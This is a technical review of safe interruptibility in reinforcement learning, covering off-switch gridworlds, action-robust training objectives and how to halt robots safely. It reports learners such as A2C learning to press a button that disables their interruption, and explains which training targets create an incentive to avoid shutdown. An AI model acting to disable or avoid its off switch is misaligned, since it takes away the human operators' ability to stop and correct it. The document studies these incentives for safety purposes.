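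Deleting interrupted runs from the training data is less promising, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, if a person stops a robot whenever it is about to walk off a ledge, only the runs that needed no help remain in the data, and the ledge looks safer than it is.

#### When one learner observes another's interruptions

A learner can also discourage a person from using a control that still works. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars earn reward for driving fast and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close. Bob's car therefore earns more reward by tailgating. If it snows and Adam needs to brake, he won't dare to, even though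 his brake works.

This thought experiment reveals a gap in the earlier definition. Even if each car ran an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own, Bob's car would still learn from Adam's interruptions because it treats them as part of the traffic. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that discarding certain experiences solves this problem if the learners can detect when an interruption occurs.

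### The off-switch gridworld

Leike and colleagues tested the difference between the two kinds of algorithm in a small simulated warehouse, where a robot moves one cell at a time. The robot gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point at every step, and the episode ends after at most 100 steps. To reach the goal, it must pass through a narrow corridor, where one cell has a 50 percent chance of interrupting it. If interrupted, the robot stays there until the episode ends and keeps losing 1 point per step. A button away from the direct path disables the interruption.

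If the direct route takes 10 steps, for example, it returns 40 without an interruption and $-100$ with one, an average of $-30$. A detour past the button takes 4 more steps and always returns 36, so a learner that maximises its average return should press the button. The researchers wanted a learner that doesn't press it, so they also scored each algorithm on a measure, hidden from the learner, that counted only the episodes without an interruption. On this measure, the detour lowers the score from 40 to 36.

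Two algorithms trained for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button that disabled its off switch. Rainbow, an off-policy method descended from Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions, as the theory predicts. Their scores on the hidden measure differed by only 4 points, so a designer who looked at scores alone could easily have missed what A2C was doing. Each algorithm ran from 20 random starting points, but the results exclude the worst quarter of the runs, which makes them look more consistent than they were.

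Rainbow's indifference depended on which action the software recorded during an interruption. When the interruption mechanism took over, Rainbow might choose to go left while the mechanism made it go up, into a wall. Leike and colleagues had to change their program so that it recorded the move up. If it had recorded the move left, Rainbow would have learned that going left in that cell often fails. That would have lowered the value of the corridor and given Rainbow a reason to press the button. An off-policy algorithm is therefore safely interruptible only if it receives a correct record of what the robot did.

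#### Robustness and indifference can conflict

Another of their gridworlds shows how this indifference can hurt performance. A robot can collect gold worth 50, and on the way it can drink a flask of whisky for an extra 5. After drinking, it moves at random 90 percent of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. The off-policy version of Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated future reward as if it could still walk straight to the gold afterwards. When the researchers gave Rainbow Sarsa's update rule, it learned to avoid the flask.

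Ignoring the loss of control was desirable when a person caused it but harmful when whisky did. Both override the agent's chosen actions, so a learning rule that ignores all overrides cannot distinguish the two cases. Leike and colleagues class robustness to disturbances as a problem that maximising reward helps to solve, since a more robust agent earns more reward. They class safe interruptibility as a specification problem, in which the reward omits something the designers care about. Training harder on the same reward makes a policy more robust to disturbances but can make it less safely interruptible.

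Designers can also supply the missing part of the specification through feedback. Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, trained a learner on preferences between short clips of behaviour instead of a fixed reward. It first learned to solve ordinary mazes with policy gradients, then received 50 items of feedback in the off-switch gridworld. In 100 repetitions, the final policy never pressed the button that disables the switch. The feedback came from a program that stood in for a person and always judged correctly according to a safe policy, so the result is weak evidence of how well real people would teach the same lesson. It does suggest that earlier policy-gradient training need not lead a learner to disable the switch.

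### Training against replaced commands

Some robust training methods add overrides to the perturbation family deliberately. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, consider an adversary that takes control at each step with probability $\alpha$ and performs the worst action it can find:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\bar\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad a_t \sim (1-\alpha)\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) .$$

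Here $\bar\pi$ is the adversary's policy. Apart from the minimisation, this is the same mixture that Orseau and Armstrong use to describe interruptions. But they want the learner to act as if the other policy would never take over again, whereas Tessler and colleagues want it to prepare for the next takeover.

The objective can favour avoiding places where an override would do the most damage. Suppose a ledge leads to the goal in five steps and gives a reward of 10, but one wrong step ends the run with no reward. A wide path gives a reward of 8 even if the adversary sometimes steers. If the adversary overrides each step with probability $\alpha = 0.1$, the chance of crossing the ledge without an override is $0.9^5$, or 59 percent. The expected reward from the ledge is therefore 5.9, so the best policy takes the wide path.

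Avoiding the ledge is different from avoiding a halt. The ledge is dangerous because the robot might take a wrong step, so freezing it there only delays it a little. Training against overrides might even make a policy easier to halt safely. If a walking robot can fall during a moment without control, this training should favour gaits that keep it balanced for that moment.

While $\alpha$ is the same in every state, the policy also cannot make overrides rarer, and its actions affect only how much reward each one loses. Tessler and colleagues mention that $\alpha$ could instead vary with the state. In that case, if pressing a button led to states with $\alpha = 0$, pressing it would improve the objective whenever the reward lost to the detour was less than the expected loss from overrides. The policy would then have the same incentive as the learner in the off-switch example, except that an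 adversary would make each override as harmful as possible.

A real halt also lasts longer than the overrides in this kind of training. The adversary's turns are independent from step to step, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the chance that it controls ten particular steps in a row is one in ten billion. For a robot that receives 50 commands a second, ten steps take a fifth of a second. Training almost certainly never included a halt as long as a minute.

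#### What the experiments measured

Tessler and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ in their main experiments on simulated robots. They tested the policies with altered masses and with random actions replacing some of the chosen ones. In most tasks, the policies did better than ordinary ones, even when nothing disturbed them. On InvertedPendulum, training against takeovers made performance worse, possibly because the adversary was strong enough to prevent the policy from balancing the pole at all.

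They also let the policy act undisturbed in training while its value estimates still allowed for an adversary. This kept most of the benefit of a related method, in which the adversary adds a little to each command, but the policy benefited from takeovers only if it experienced them in training.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, returned to the smaller kind of disturbance, where an adversary can change each command by at most $\epsilon$, set between 0.1 and 0.3 depending on the task. They estimate the policy's return under the worst series of changes, without training an adversary, and train the policy partly to raise that estimate. With PPO, this increased the return on Walker2D from 1,319 to 1,936 under the strongest attack and from 4,324 to 4,705 without disturbance.

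A halt is far outside this family. To cancel a command of 1, the adversary needs a change of $-1$, more than three times the largest limit in the paper. The paper's policies could therefore be very robust by its measure without ever having lost control during training.

Nie and colleagues also trained policies with the methods of Tessler and colleagues and found that these often performed much worse than usual when undisturbed. On HalfCheetah, the better of the two methods had an undisturbed return of 1,461, compared with 9,745 for the standard algorithm it was based on. On Hopper the loss was small, 2,865 compared with 3,155, and under one of the stronger attacks the adversarially trained policy did more than twice as well as the standard one. A low undisturbed return might mean that a policy has given up fast movements in which an override would lose it a lot of reward, or equally that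 training failed. The return alone isn't enough to tell which.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a policy trained with RARL or domain randomization prevents a halt when it can. The evidence that such training could teach a policy to avoid halts comes from the training objectives and from gridworld experiments, where the learners faced interruptions but not pushes or changed physics.

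#### Counting takeovers that never happened

Q-learning's indifference comes from its target, and a designer can remove it by changing the target. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, wanted systems such as power grids to be ready for rare attacks without having to experience any in training. They replaced the value of the next state with

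$$V(s') = (1 - \kappa)\max_{a} Q(s', a) + \kappa \min_{a} Q(s', a) ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the assumed probability that an attacker is in control. When $\kappa = 0$, this is ordinary Q-learning. On the short route, where the best action is worth 10 and the worst 0, it gives 9 for $\kappa = 0.1$ and 5 for $\kappa = 0.5$. Above $\kappa = 0.2$, the learner takes the detour and disables the halt, although no one has ever halted it.

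The algorithm is still off-policy, so being off-policy does not guarantee that a learner is indifferent to halts. That depends on whether the target assumes that the learner will stay in control. Klima and colleagues' method lets the designer specify other controllers besides an attacker, including random failures. A designer could prepare a robot for power cuts by specifying a controller that does nothing, but this would also give the robot a reason to avoid being switched off.

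The incentive to prevent takeovers should become stronger as the algorithms improve, because a learner that optimizes the takeover objective better will also make better use of any button that prevents takeovers. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gives a method for optimizing this objective, and the amount of data the method needs grows at the slowest rate theoretically possible.

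### An override that looks like a push

A policy that doesn't tend to avoid halts can still behave badly when one ends. Some controllers estimate the disturbance acting on them and add a correction to cancel it. In the one-dimensional example, such a policy can estimate the last push as the difference between the movement it observed and the command it gave, $\hat{w} = x_{t+1} - x_t - u_t$. Its next command is then $-k(x - r) - \hat{w}$.

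Suppose the system is at $x = 1$ with the target at 0 and $k = 0.5$, and someone replaces the policy's commands with zero without any signal to the policy. The policy commands $-0.5$ and nothing moves, as if a push of 0.5 had opposed it. It then issues a larger command, and the apparent push grows. In the table, the person releases the system at the third step.

| Step | Estimated push | Command | Command that takes effect | New position |
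|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The system overshoots its target by half a unit. The error grows with the length of the halt, because each overridden step adds another $-0.5$ to the command. If the person had waited until the eleventh step, the command would have been $-5.5$ and the system would have landed at $-4.5$. In a real machine, limits on motor strength would usually make the jump smaller, but a sudden movement after a long stop is dangerous to anyone who has stepped in to look at the robot.

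The remedy is to give the policy the action that took effect. The policy then computes $\hat{w} = 1 - 1 - 0 = 0$, keeps commanding $-0.5$ throughout the halt, and moves to 0.5 on release, as it would have done without the halt. Leike and colleagues made the same correction to Rainbow's training data, which kept Rainbow from learning the wrong lesson. The policy here has stopped learning, so the correction prevents a wrong estimate instead.

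This calculation is only an illustration, and trained networks may behave differently. Peng and colleagues' recurrent policy received its previous action as an input and had trained on widely varied joint damping, so it could in principle respond to an override as it would to a stiff joint. A network never trained on a complete loss of movement might also respond in a way that no simple formula predicts. Engineers could check by overriding a policy's commands for different lengths of time, with and without giving it a correct record of the applied action, and measuring the first movement after release.

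### Stopping a robot that has to keep its balance

The simplest way to build a halt is to keep it outside the policy, as the camera-based system in *Tripwire* does. The policy never trains with the stop, so it can't learn to avoid it. If engineers later train the policy on the recorded stops, whether it learns to avoid them depends on the learning rule. *GAINS*, for instance, penalizes the step before a human takeover, which gives the policy a reason to avoid interventions.

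An external stop suits an arm that can hold its position with its brakes on. A walking robot needs its motors to stay upright, and setting its commands to zero mid-stride may make it fall on the person who pressed the button. A safe stop therefore usually requires the policy to act, for example by placing both feet and lowering the body before the power goes off.

That makes stopping partly a goal, which engineers can train like any other. They can give the policy a "stop" input and reward it for standing still whenever that input is on. *HugWBC* already does something similar when another controller takes over the arms. The reward for stopping has to be high enough that the policy doesn't gain by avoiding the command, and low enough that it doesn't gain by provoking it.

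Orseau and Armstrong identified a related difficulty with scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's shutdown at two every morning. A learner that acts as if no one will ever interrupt it again won't put down what it is carrying just before two. They suggest that preparing for a known halt without resisting it may require a completely different solution from indifference. Engineers could keep a hard cut-off outside the policy in case the trained stop fails, but the robot would then stop unprepared.
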